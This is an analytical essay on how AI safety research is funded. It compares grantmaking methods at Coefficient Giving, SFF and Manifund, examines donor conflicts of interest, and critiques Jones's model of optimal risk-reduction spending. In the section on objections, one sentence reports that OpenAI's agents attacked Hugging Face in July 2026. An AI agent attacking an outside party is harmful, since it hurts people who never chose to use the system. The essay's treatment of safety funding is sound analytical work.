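The calculation counts Coefficient's later grant as a return, but the grant is a cost and the return would be useful research, which Resolution is too new to have produced much of. Small funders who judged themselves this way would have a reason to fund whatever they expected Coefficient to like, which would concentrate the field's choices even further. Manifund also published the figure while raising money, and chose the example because it had turned out so well. Someone else might have funded Timaeus anyway.

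Another of Manifund's examples, a $190,000 regrant in January 2024, has a clearer connection to research. It paid consultants to help develop 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. The resulting benchmark, WMDP, became the standard for research on making models forget such knowledge, and researchers who received none of the money now use it to measure their progress.

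### Programme officers, panels and regrantors

The three main ways of allocating grants put very different amounts of money in each person's hands.

| | Programme officers | Panel of recommenders | Individual regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | SFF's Main Round, 2026 | Manifund's programme, 2025 |
| People | 43 on AI teams | 12 | 13 |
| Grants | $1 billion expected | $63.1 million | $2 million |
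| Average per person | $23 million | $5.3 million | $0.15 million |

Programme officers are full-time staff who look for projects and investigate them. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff took 12 days from first discussion to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. But Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, so researchers its staff don't know may struggle to get noticed.

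Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. That probably favours large grants, since investigating a $20 million proposal is unlikely to take 100 times as much work as a $200,000 one. It may also help explain why Coefficient passed its career grants, which are mostly small, to BlueDot.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a system called the S-Process. Part-time recommenders study the applications and estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The donors also enter numbers, and the fund calculates its recommendations from both sets.

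How a fund combines its recommenders' opinions can determine which projects get funded. In the following invented example, two recommenders score two projects for a fund with $1 million.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| First recommender's score | 9 | 2 |
| Second recommender's score | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Grant if the highest average wins | $1 million | $0 |
| Grant if each recommender controls half | $500,000 | $500,000 |

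Averaging people's ratings favours projects that most of them like. Giving each person a separate budget lets one enthusiast fund a project that the others think is poor, which should produce a wider range of research and probably more failures.

Regrantors have the most individual discretion, because each one spends a personal budget. Manifund argues that somebody's first $100,000 of grants will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000, since most people know of a few good opportunities that others have missed. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly a list of successes.

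SFF also relies on individuals. About 40 people can approve quick "speculation grants" from budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each, and over 95% of the applications that SFF's panels evaluated in past rounds had already received one of these grants. An applicant may therefore need to convince one person before a panel considers the proposal.

A fair test of these methods would give each the same applications. SFF's 2026 round came fairly close to doing this with different panels.

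### The track that outgrew its budget

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its main grant round, each with its own recommenders. According to SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026), these recommenders focus on the value their track is named after. Every application guaranteed a place in the round goes to all three tracks. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* said the Main Track would have the largest budget because it covered many values.

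| 2026 track | Recommenders | Estimate ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom | 3 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | – | – | 10.4 |
| Total | 12 | 14–28 | 63.1 |

The "Synthetic Mean Recommender" is presumably an artificial panel member that averages the real members' scores. The Freedom Track received about eight times the upper end of its estimate and nearly half of all the money. In the 2024 round, it accounted for 17% of the $19.4 million recommended, while the Main Track accounted for 61%.

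If SFF had instead divided the $63.1 million in proportion to the midpoints of its estimates ($15 million for the Main Track and $3 million for each of the others), the Freedom Track would have received about $9 million and the Main Track $45 million. The procedure therefore allocated an extra $22 million according to the judgement of three people. The other tracks may also have favoured some of the organisations they chose, so we can't assume that those organisations would have lost the whole amount.

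Moskovitz joined the round as a second donor, which helps explain why the total was so high. But Jaan Tallinn's $34.1 million alone exceeded the estimate for the whole round. SFF's published totals don't show how much each donor put through each track, so outsiders can't tell whether the Freedom Track grew because its recommenders were unusually enthusiastic or because a donor gave their opinions more weight.

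After the calculation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, did not pass on some applications that the evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. It says these organisations had no power to approve or veto anything, and that its earlier messages wrongly suggested they did.

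### Whether research directions follow the money

A public dataset of 323 events shows how safety research and its funding changed from 2005 to June 2026. It records when organisations opened or closed, published important work or received grants. Its compiler linked each event to a source and assigned it to one of 18 research directions. To measure research activity, the compiler searched for preprints with keywords for each direction.

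| Direction | What happened to the research | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | From 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025 | Only $1.04 million of listed grants |
| Evaluation | Became a major direction from 2022 | Nothing listed before 2024, then $96.7 million |
| AI control | A formal research agenda by 2023 | Grants to Redwood Research from 2021 |
| Training on human preferences | From 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 | No listed grants |
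| Agent foundations (mathematical theories of idealised agents) | Few events after 2021 | More money than its number of papers would predict |

Money for AI control seems to have arrived before the papers, as we would expect if donors decided which directions grew. But the grants to Redwood began two years before the agenda took shape, so donors may have backed a group of researchers who later came up with the idea. Training on human preferences grew because companies needed it for their products.

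The compiler estimates that interpretability has 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the average across all research directions. That estimate could easily be wrong because the grant total is so small. Adding one missing $10 million grant would cut the figure to about 3.5. The dataset also leaves out what companies such as Anthropic spend on their own interpretability research.

It covers few grants overall, listing 79 worth $764 million, while Manifund's Trace database has over 4,900 worth $3.5 billion. The compiler also assigned the entire budgets of some government institutes to one direction. Nearly 80% of the money for evaluation comes from institutes in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, which also do other work.

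These problems affect the dataset's claim that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset lists $177 million in individual grants from Coefficient over the funder's whole history, about half of what Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. Because so many grants are missing, the claim is probably wrong for 2025, when philanthropists committed at least $500 million and the British and American institutes had about $98 million.

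The paper counts may also miss early work, because they rely on keyword searches and researchers may study a problem for years before they settle on a name for it. The compiler also collected recent events more thoroughly than old ones. He rightly treats his explanations for why research directions rose or fell as interpretation. A better study would use Trace's grants to check whether changes in funding regularly come before changes in the number of papers.

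### Whether donors have narrowed the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have formed a community whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforce one another. They examined online forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. If the same donors fund several of these, newcomers may learn which problems matter from the people who will later judge their grant applications.

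Large donors influence safety research partly by funding training. MATS, a donor-funded mentoring programme, takes around 100 people a year and accepts 4–7% of applicants. More than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving, and they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Many would probably have entered the field anyway, since applicants to such a selective programme tend to be committed already, but MATS may still have influenced what they chose to work on.

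Some funders deliberately limit what they support. Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who wants to study bias in hiring software has to find funding elsewhere, and companies have been paying less attention to bias too.

One reply is that donors focus on catastrophe because other funders had neglected it. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends philanthropy's role on similar grounds in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, arguing that governments move too slowly to create safeguards for AI and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. This is a good reason for donors to fund safety research, but they may still all be funding similar people.

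A range of funders can limit the influence of a few large donors. Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems, and Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. Their grants are much smaller than Coefficient's, but a researcher with an unusual idea may need only one funder to support it.

The strongest evidence against the criticism is that most safety papers seem to have no direct connection to these donors. Only about 16% of safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Donors could still influence the rest indirectly, by paying for the training, benchmarks and early papers that other researchers build on.

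A researcher could help settle the question by using Klinger and colleagues' measures of diversity to compare papers with and without a link to a donor. If the linked papers were narrower, as company papers were, the criticism would look stronger. It would still be unclear whether donors had narrowed those researchers' interests or had chosen people with similar interests.

### Conflicts of interest

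Some funders of safety research have made money from the companies that the research is meant to check. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer gain personally when Anthropic does well, but the amount they can give away still depends partly on its share price.

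Personal ties between funders and AI companies are hard to give up. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that he now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. A safety group may reasonably wonder whether criticising Anthropic will affect its next grant application, though none of this shows that anyone has made a bad grant.

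Regrantors and advisers have similar conflicts of interest. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs, and some of the groups they fund test those labs' models. SFF funds FAR.AI and also consulted it, among other organisations, about disputed grants, some of which may have been for FAR.AI's competitors.

Under an October 2026 policy, Coefficient will give its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to address conflicts of interest from its own investments. For example, a funder that owned shares in a company that tests AI models could profit by lobbying for a law that required such tests. By default, Coefficient will donate the shares as soon as it receives them, which removes that incentive.

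Coefficient could still benefit indirectly. It has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If the shares become valuable, the charity will need less from Coefficient, which could then spend more on other causes. Coefficient could have avoided this by choosing a charity it would never otherwise fund. The effect is probably small, since the charity could use far more money than it has. The policy applies to future investments, so it doesn't seem to cover the older Anthropic stake.

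A much larger conflict may come from new donors. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would give $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient's forecast for 2026.

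That money could greatly reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. But as The Next Web points out, the wealth comes from the same few AI companies whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it away. Coefficient is popular with Anthropic's executives, so the same grantmakers may also distribute much of the money. Astralis has taken the strictest position by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees. If most new safety money comes from these sources, few other funders will be able to do the same.

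## Deciding whether a gap is a shortfall and what would reduce it

Anthropic's founders may soon be able to give AI safety more each year than Coefficient Giving does. Whether the money would do much good depends on what it could buy, which we can't work out from a ratio of budgets. We need the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar.

### One ratio, two answers

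In this invented example, a small field has a hundredth of a large field's budget. The last two columns show two alternative versions of the small field.

| | Large field | Small field, hiring easy | Small field, hiring hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Benefit so far | $30 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Average return per dollar | $3.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
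| Benefit of the next $10 million | $15 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| Marginal return per dollar | $1.50 | $4.00 | $0.80 |

Moving $10 million from the large field to the small one gains $25 million where hiring is easy and loses $7 million where it is hard. Judging the fields by their average results would lead to the wrong choice in both cases. The small field where hiring is easy has a poor record because it spent its early money training people who are only now ready to work. The one where hiring is hard has an excellent record, but it has already hired everyone who can do the job.

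Even a field that deserves more money doesn't need an equal budget. Suppose the first small field's marginal return halves each time its budget doubles. At about $267 million, its return would fall to $1.50, the same as the large field's. The transfers should stop there, although the large field's budget would still be about 37 times the small field's.

The comparison also depends on who is deciding. A donor can't redirect the money Amazon spends on data centres, so they should compare safety research with other things they could fund, such as malaria nets. A government that could tax computing would have to compare safety research with frontier AI.

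### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to calculate how much safety is worth comes from a Stanford economist, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. He imagines a society with income *y*, which it can consume (*c*) or spend on reducing risk (*x*). At the end of a period of *T* years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*, which falls as *x* rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, which a discount factor *β* reduces slightly because it lies in the future. The society chooses *x* to maximise

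*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

and *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction people get from consumption. At the best level of spending, giving up one more dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the lower risk helps:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives the central formula:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing risk. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and yearly consumption is about $56,000 per person, so *v* is about 180. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

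This is only a rough answer, because the risk and the elasticity both change as spending rises. Jones gets a fuller answer by assuming that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best spending level is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

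| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5 |

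Greater risk always justifies more spending, but the amount worth spending doesn't always rise with how effective the spending is. If spending barely reduces the risk, little of it is worthwhile, and if it is very effective, a smaller amount is enough to remove most of the risk that spending can remove.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of American GDP a year is usually justified. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion. That is about 167 times what the funders in Manifund's table expect to commit to AI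 safety in 2026.

Much of that wouldn't be research, because the model covers anything that costs money and lowers the risk, including deploying AI more slowly. Jones's main comparison is with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity.

### A problem with the timing

The baseline result seems to fail a simple cost-benefit check, because the spending would cost about four times what the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at the end of the decade at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP (consumption equals GDP in the model).

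The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, which is easiest to see in Jones's condition for spending nothing. He multiplies the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP (0.5) by the number of years of spending (10) and the value of the removable risk (0.6 years of GDP). The result is 3, so the first dollar returns about $3 of benefit, and the society should spend nothing only if the result is below 1. But the calculation counts the ten years in the benefit and not in the cost, although ten years of spending cost ten times as much as one. When the ten years are counted in both, the first dollar returns only 30 to 40 cents.

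After this correction, justifying the same spending takes ten times the risk. In the baseline, the best amount to spend would be 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10%, 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and zero for a risk of 1%. The simulation averages would fall too. Jones's book version keeps the original conclusion in its abstract.

That doesn't mean AI safety has enough money. Many AI researchers think the risk is well above 1%. A survey of more than 2,500 of them, which Jones cites, found a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The assumed effectiveness is also a guess, and a pessimistic one for such a small field, because it implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about one in nine million.

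We can ask what an extra $1 billion would have to achieve to be worth spending. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The spending is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 3.4 million, even if we place no value on foreigners or future generations. A reliable method for catching deceptive models could easily reduce the risk by that much, but bidding up the salaries of existing researchers might not.

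In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. The general argument is sound, since a tiny reduction in a risk to everybody is worth a great deal. But it still needs evidence that additional spending would achieve that reduction, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

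### The proposal to spend a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. People often quote this figure, partly because *Science* published the paper in May 2024 and its signatories include Turing Award winners.

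The number seems to be a judgement about priorities and isn't based on a cost-benefit calculation. Jones's model can't supply one, because it gives a share of GDP and doesn't cover research budgets. His 1% of GDP would be about 16 times OpenAI's R&D expense for 2025.

If each extra 1% of research in an area does a fixed amount of good, whatever the area's size, the best split between safety research and all other research is in proportion to those two amounts. Safety should get a third if 1% more safety research does half as much good as 1% more of all other research, half if it does equal good, and about 9% if it does a tenth as much. People who think AI is likely to be safe anyway and people who expect disaster will estimate these amounts very differently, and neither group can point to a measurement.

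The proposal would also require a large increase in safety spending. A third of OpenAI's R&D in 2025 was $6.4 billion, more than 11 times what all the philanthropists in Manifund's table committed that year. At the safety field's average of about $0.51 million per person, that would pay for 12,500 people, and the whole field has about 1,100. OpenAI could spend much of the money on computing rather than staff, since its R&D costs $6.4 million per employee. But a company that had to reach a third quickly would be tempted to relabel instruction training and cyber security as safety.

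A fixed share rises automatically as research budgets grow, and if every developer had to meet it, complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to competitors. These advantages are reasons to set some minimum, but they apply equally to 10% and to a third.

### When buyers choose the wrong technology

Climate and medicine have buyers, so the question there is whether the buyers' money steers research to the right places. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, gives five reasons why it may not:

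- Some technologies harm or benefit people who don't pay for them.
- Some products sell at a much larger markup over cost than others.
- Researchers may favour work that is exciting or good for their reputations.
- Technologies can make some groups richer and others poorer, which the market ignores.
- Companies may all crowd into one approach because nobody coordinates a move to a better one.

He estimates the effects of only the first two, because they are easier to measure and a government can correct them without guessing which inventions will succeed. He thinks companies and scientists usually make such guesses better than governments do.

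Pollution is the clearest case of a shortfall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company can afford one of two AI projects, each costing $10 million. The first saves gas plants $15 million. The second saves wind farms $8 million and prevents 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which is worth $100 a tonne to everyone else. The second project is worth $18 million to society, but the company builds the first because wind farms would pay at most $8 million for the second. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would give the second project's buyers a reason to pay for the $10 million benefit of lower emissions too.

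In medicine, part of the problem is that markups differ between treatments. Acemoglu's example is Yervoy, a skin cancer drug that went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. Preventive treatments tend to have lower markups, so a company with a good drug-design model will probably use it for late-stage disease. Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, which have little evidence of benefit.

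These distortions can reinforce themselves. In Acemoglu's model, the number of new technologies in a field is proportional to *S*^(1/(1 − *d*)), where *S* is the number of scientists and *d* measures how much they benefit from each other's work. If *d* is 0, doubling the number of scientists doubles the output. If *d* is 0.5, doubling the number of scientists quadruples the output, so each scientist is twice as productive in the bigger field. Individual scientists then have a good reason to join the bigger field, even if society would gain from a move to the smaller one.

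Acemoglu used data from earlier studies of car engines, medical research and industrial automation to estimate how easily one technology replaces another and how strongly past advances in a technology favour further advances in it. He found sizeable distortions in all three, though he calls the evidence suggestive, and his figures for external harms are rough. None of his estimates is for AI in climate or drug discovery. Still, his argument is a reason to look for shortfalls in particular uses within each field. For example, drug discovery as a whole may have plenty of money after Isomorphic's last funding round while neglected diseases still have far too little.

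### Three objections

One objection to giving safety research more money is that the field needs people more than capital. Suppose 1,000 researchers earn $200,000 each, and funders raise the budget from $200 million to $300 million. If only 100 more people can do the work, and the funders spend everything on salaries, average pay rises to about $273,000. The extra $100 million has added 100 researchers at $1 million each, five times the original salary.

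Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, meaning the time of its own grantmakers. A shortage of grantmakers implies that good projects are going without money, which is nearly the opposite of this objection. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down proposals, "even good ones", so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

Other funders seem short of grantmakers too. The OpenAI Foundation had named only three people on its AI resilience team by November 2026, according to Manifund, and Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from two calls it was due to decide by the summer. It is less clear whether Coefficient is still short of grantmakers. It said it was hiring aggressively, but a few weeks later, in mid-October, its careers page listed no open roles, possibly because it had filled them.

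Coefficient, which would like to give more, does say elsewhere in the same post that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and this supports the objection. But the shortage partly reflects past funding, because groups need time to hire and train people. Coefficient therefore argues that money today is worth more to these groups than the same amount in two years.

Grant rounds give some direct evidence of how much more money the field could use. In 2026, a round run by grantmaking.ai, a new project at Manifund, attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the $1 million available paid for 33 grants averaging about $30,000. If all the winners were among the 91, funding the other 58 at the same average would have taken about $1.8 million more.

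The Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience is similar on a larger scale. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* cover 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024. By the fund's own account, seven ended above its estimate and none below. The 2026 main round ended at more than twice the top of its estimate. Donors and their advisers clearly keep finding more that they want to support. Nobody seems to have checked whether the last grants in each round turned out as well as the first, which would be better to know.

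None of this shows that the field could use several billion dollars at once. Grants are growing about 3.3-fold in 2026, so if the number of people grew by 30%, money per person would rise about 2.5-fold. Some of the increase would pay for computing, which many groups lack, but funders should worry if salaries rise much faster than staff numbers or if grantees' reserves pile up. As a precaution, funders can tie later payments to hiring, as Coefficient did with $52 million of its grant to Resolution.

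A second objection is that capabilities spending makes safety research possible. Researchers can't study how a frontier model deceives people until one exists, and better models also help with coding and experiments. This is true, but it probably changes the comparison only modestly. Suppose $1 billion of capabilities spending made all the safety research that philanthropists fund 1% more productive. On $1.85 billion of grants, that gain would be worth about $18.5 million, or less than 2 cents per dollar of capabilities spending. Even a 10% gain would be worth under 19 cents. Faster progress also leaves less time to solve safety problems before the next model arrives, which could cancel the benefit.

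The third objection is that customers already pay for reliability. A bank won't buy an AI agent that moves money to the wrong account, so developers have a strong reason to prevent such mistakes, and public money for that research would largely replace company money. But customers pay much less to prevent harm to other people. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wasn't a customer that could have taken its business elsewhere. Donors and governments should therefore leave ordinary reliability to the market and fund work on risks to outsiders.

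### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy will do little if it addresses the wrong cause. More grants won't shorten a clinical trial, and free computing won't help a group that has nobody to run experiments.

| Cause | Remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| No buyer | Pooled grants from AI companies | Yes, on a small scale |
| No buyer | Prizes for safety research | Yes, on a small scale |
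| No buyer | A prize for inspections between AI companies | Announced, with no award reported |
| No buyer | A legally required share for safety | Apparently not in AI |
| No buyer | A tax on AI chips to pay for safety research | Apparently not |
| Too few people | Training and career grants | Yes |
| No computing | Donated or public computing | Yes, but supply falls far short of demand |
| Costly trials | Purchase commitments for medicines | Yes, mostly for products near or past approval |
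| Unpriced pollution | A carbon price | Yes, in many countries |

**Pooled grants.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023. The fund has made two rounds of grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. For the second round, the Forum asked for proposals in late 2024, received more than 100, and in December 2025 announced 11 winners, who shared just over $5 million.

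The fund shows that competing developers can jointly pay for outside research, but also that such an arrangement can easily fade. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, closed, and the forum took over in 2025. Manifund found no new grants or news in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Members made no public promise of yearly payments, so they have no obligation to refill it. A fund that collected a fixed fraction of each member's R&D spending would be steadier, and 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending alone would have brought in $19 million.

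**Prizes.** The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran SafeBench, a competition for new ways to measure AI risks. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winning entries, which shared $250,000. Three won $50,000 each, including Cybench, a test of models' hacking skills. Prizes let a funder pay only for finished work, but researchers have to cover their own costs until then, so prizes suit people who already have salaries and computing. They can also reward research that would have happened anyway.

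The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $5–20 million prize for starting inspections between AI companies is a more unusual idea. Jaan Tallinn guarantees $5 million and will add up to $5 million more, at $1 for every $2 from other donors, so reaching $20 million would take $10 million from others.

Nobody seems to have won it yet. In early 2026, OpenAI was spending $20 million about every three hours, so the money alone is unlikely to persuade a large developer to let a competitor inspect its systems, but it might persuade a smaller organisation to do the negotiating.

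The IFP has proposed donor-funded prizes for technology to verify what AI developers are doing. Prizes may suit this technology better than general safety research, because judges can test whether a device detects tampering, while it is much harder to define in advance what would count as solving alignment.

**Required shares and taxes.** OpenAI's 20% pledge is the closest thing AI has to a spending share, but outsiders couldn't check whether the company kept it. A law requiring a share would need definitions and an auditor. The American part of the Human Genome Project, a precedent from public science, set aside 3% and later 5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. This funded grants steadily, though critics doubted that the research influenced the main project much.

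A required minimum can also lead companies that already spend more to cut back. Some large Indian companies did so after India began requiring them in 2014 to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. An AI law would have the same weakness if the required share were below what the more careful developers already spend.

Jones suggests a tax on GPUs. If chips made up half of the four large companies' $730 billion of capex in 2026 (an invented share), a 0.5% tax on them would raise about $1.8 billion, roughly as much as all the grants in Manifund's table. A tax avoids arguments about which company projects count as safety, but the government would need enough good grantmakers to double the field's funding in a year.

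**Training and career grants** are the obvious remedy for a shortage of people, and funders can award them quickly. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, says it has supported 200 career changes.

These figures don't show how many people would have switched anyway. A programme could find out by following the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in safety two years later (invented figures), the programme would have added about one person to the field for every five it accepted. At $100,000 per place, each additional person would have cost $500,000. That may still be worth paying, but it is five times the figure a funder would get by dividing the budget by the number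 of alumni.

Donated computing, such as NVIDIA's commitment to British researchers, helps groups that have good experiments but lack the machines to run them. The allocation should change as the experiments do, because a fixed allowance can leave one group with idle chips while another waits. Governments could also require developers to reserve some computing for outside safety researchers, though no government appears to have done so.

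A **purchase commitment** is a promise by a government or donor to buy a medicine that doesn't yet have a profitable market. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the best-known one, a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumonia vaccines. Manufacturers agreed to a low long-term price in return for extra payments on early doses, and millions of children in poor countries received the vaccines. But the vaccines were already on sale or in late development, so this is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can start research.

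England has tried something similar for antibiotics. Since 2022, its health service has paid a fixed yearly fee for two of them, however many doses doctors use. Doctors can therefore hold the drugs in reserve without reducing the manufacturer's income. Again, both antibiotics were already approved.

The size of a new commitment should depend on where drug development is stuck. Paul and colleagues estimate that one medicine costs $873 million at 2008 prices, of which $464 million goes to the stages from Phase II to approval. Both figures leave out the cost of tying up money for years, so an actual commitment would have to be larger. If AI has already produced good candidates for a neglected disease, a commitment based on the smaller figure may be enough to get them into trials. Otherwise, companies would also have to recover the cost of finding candidates.
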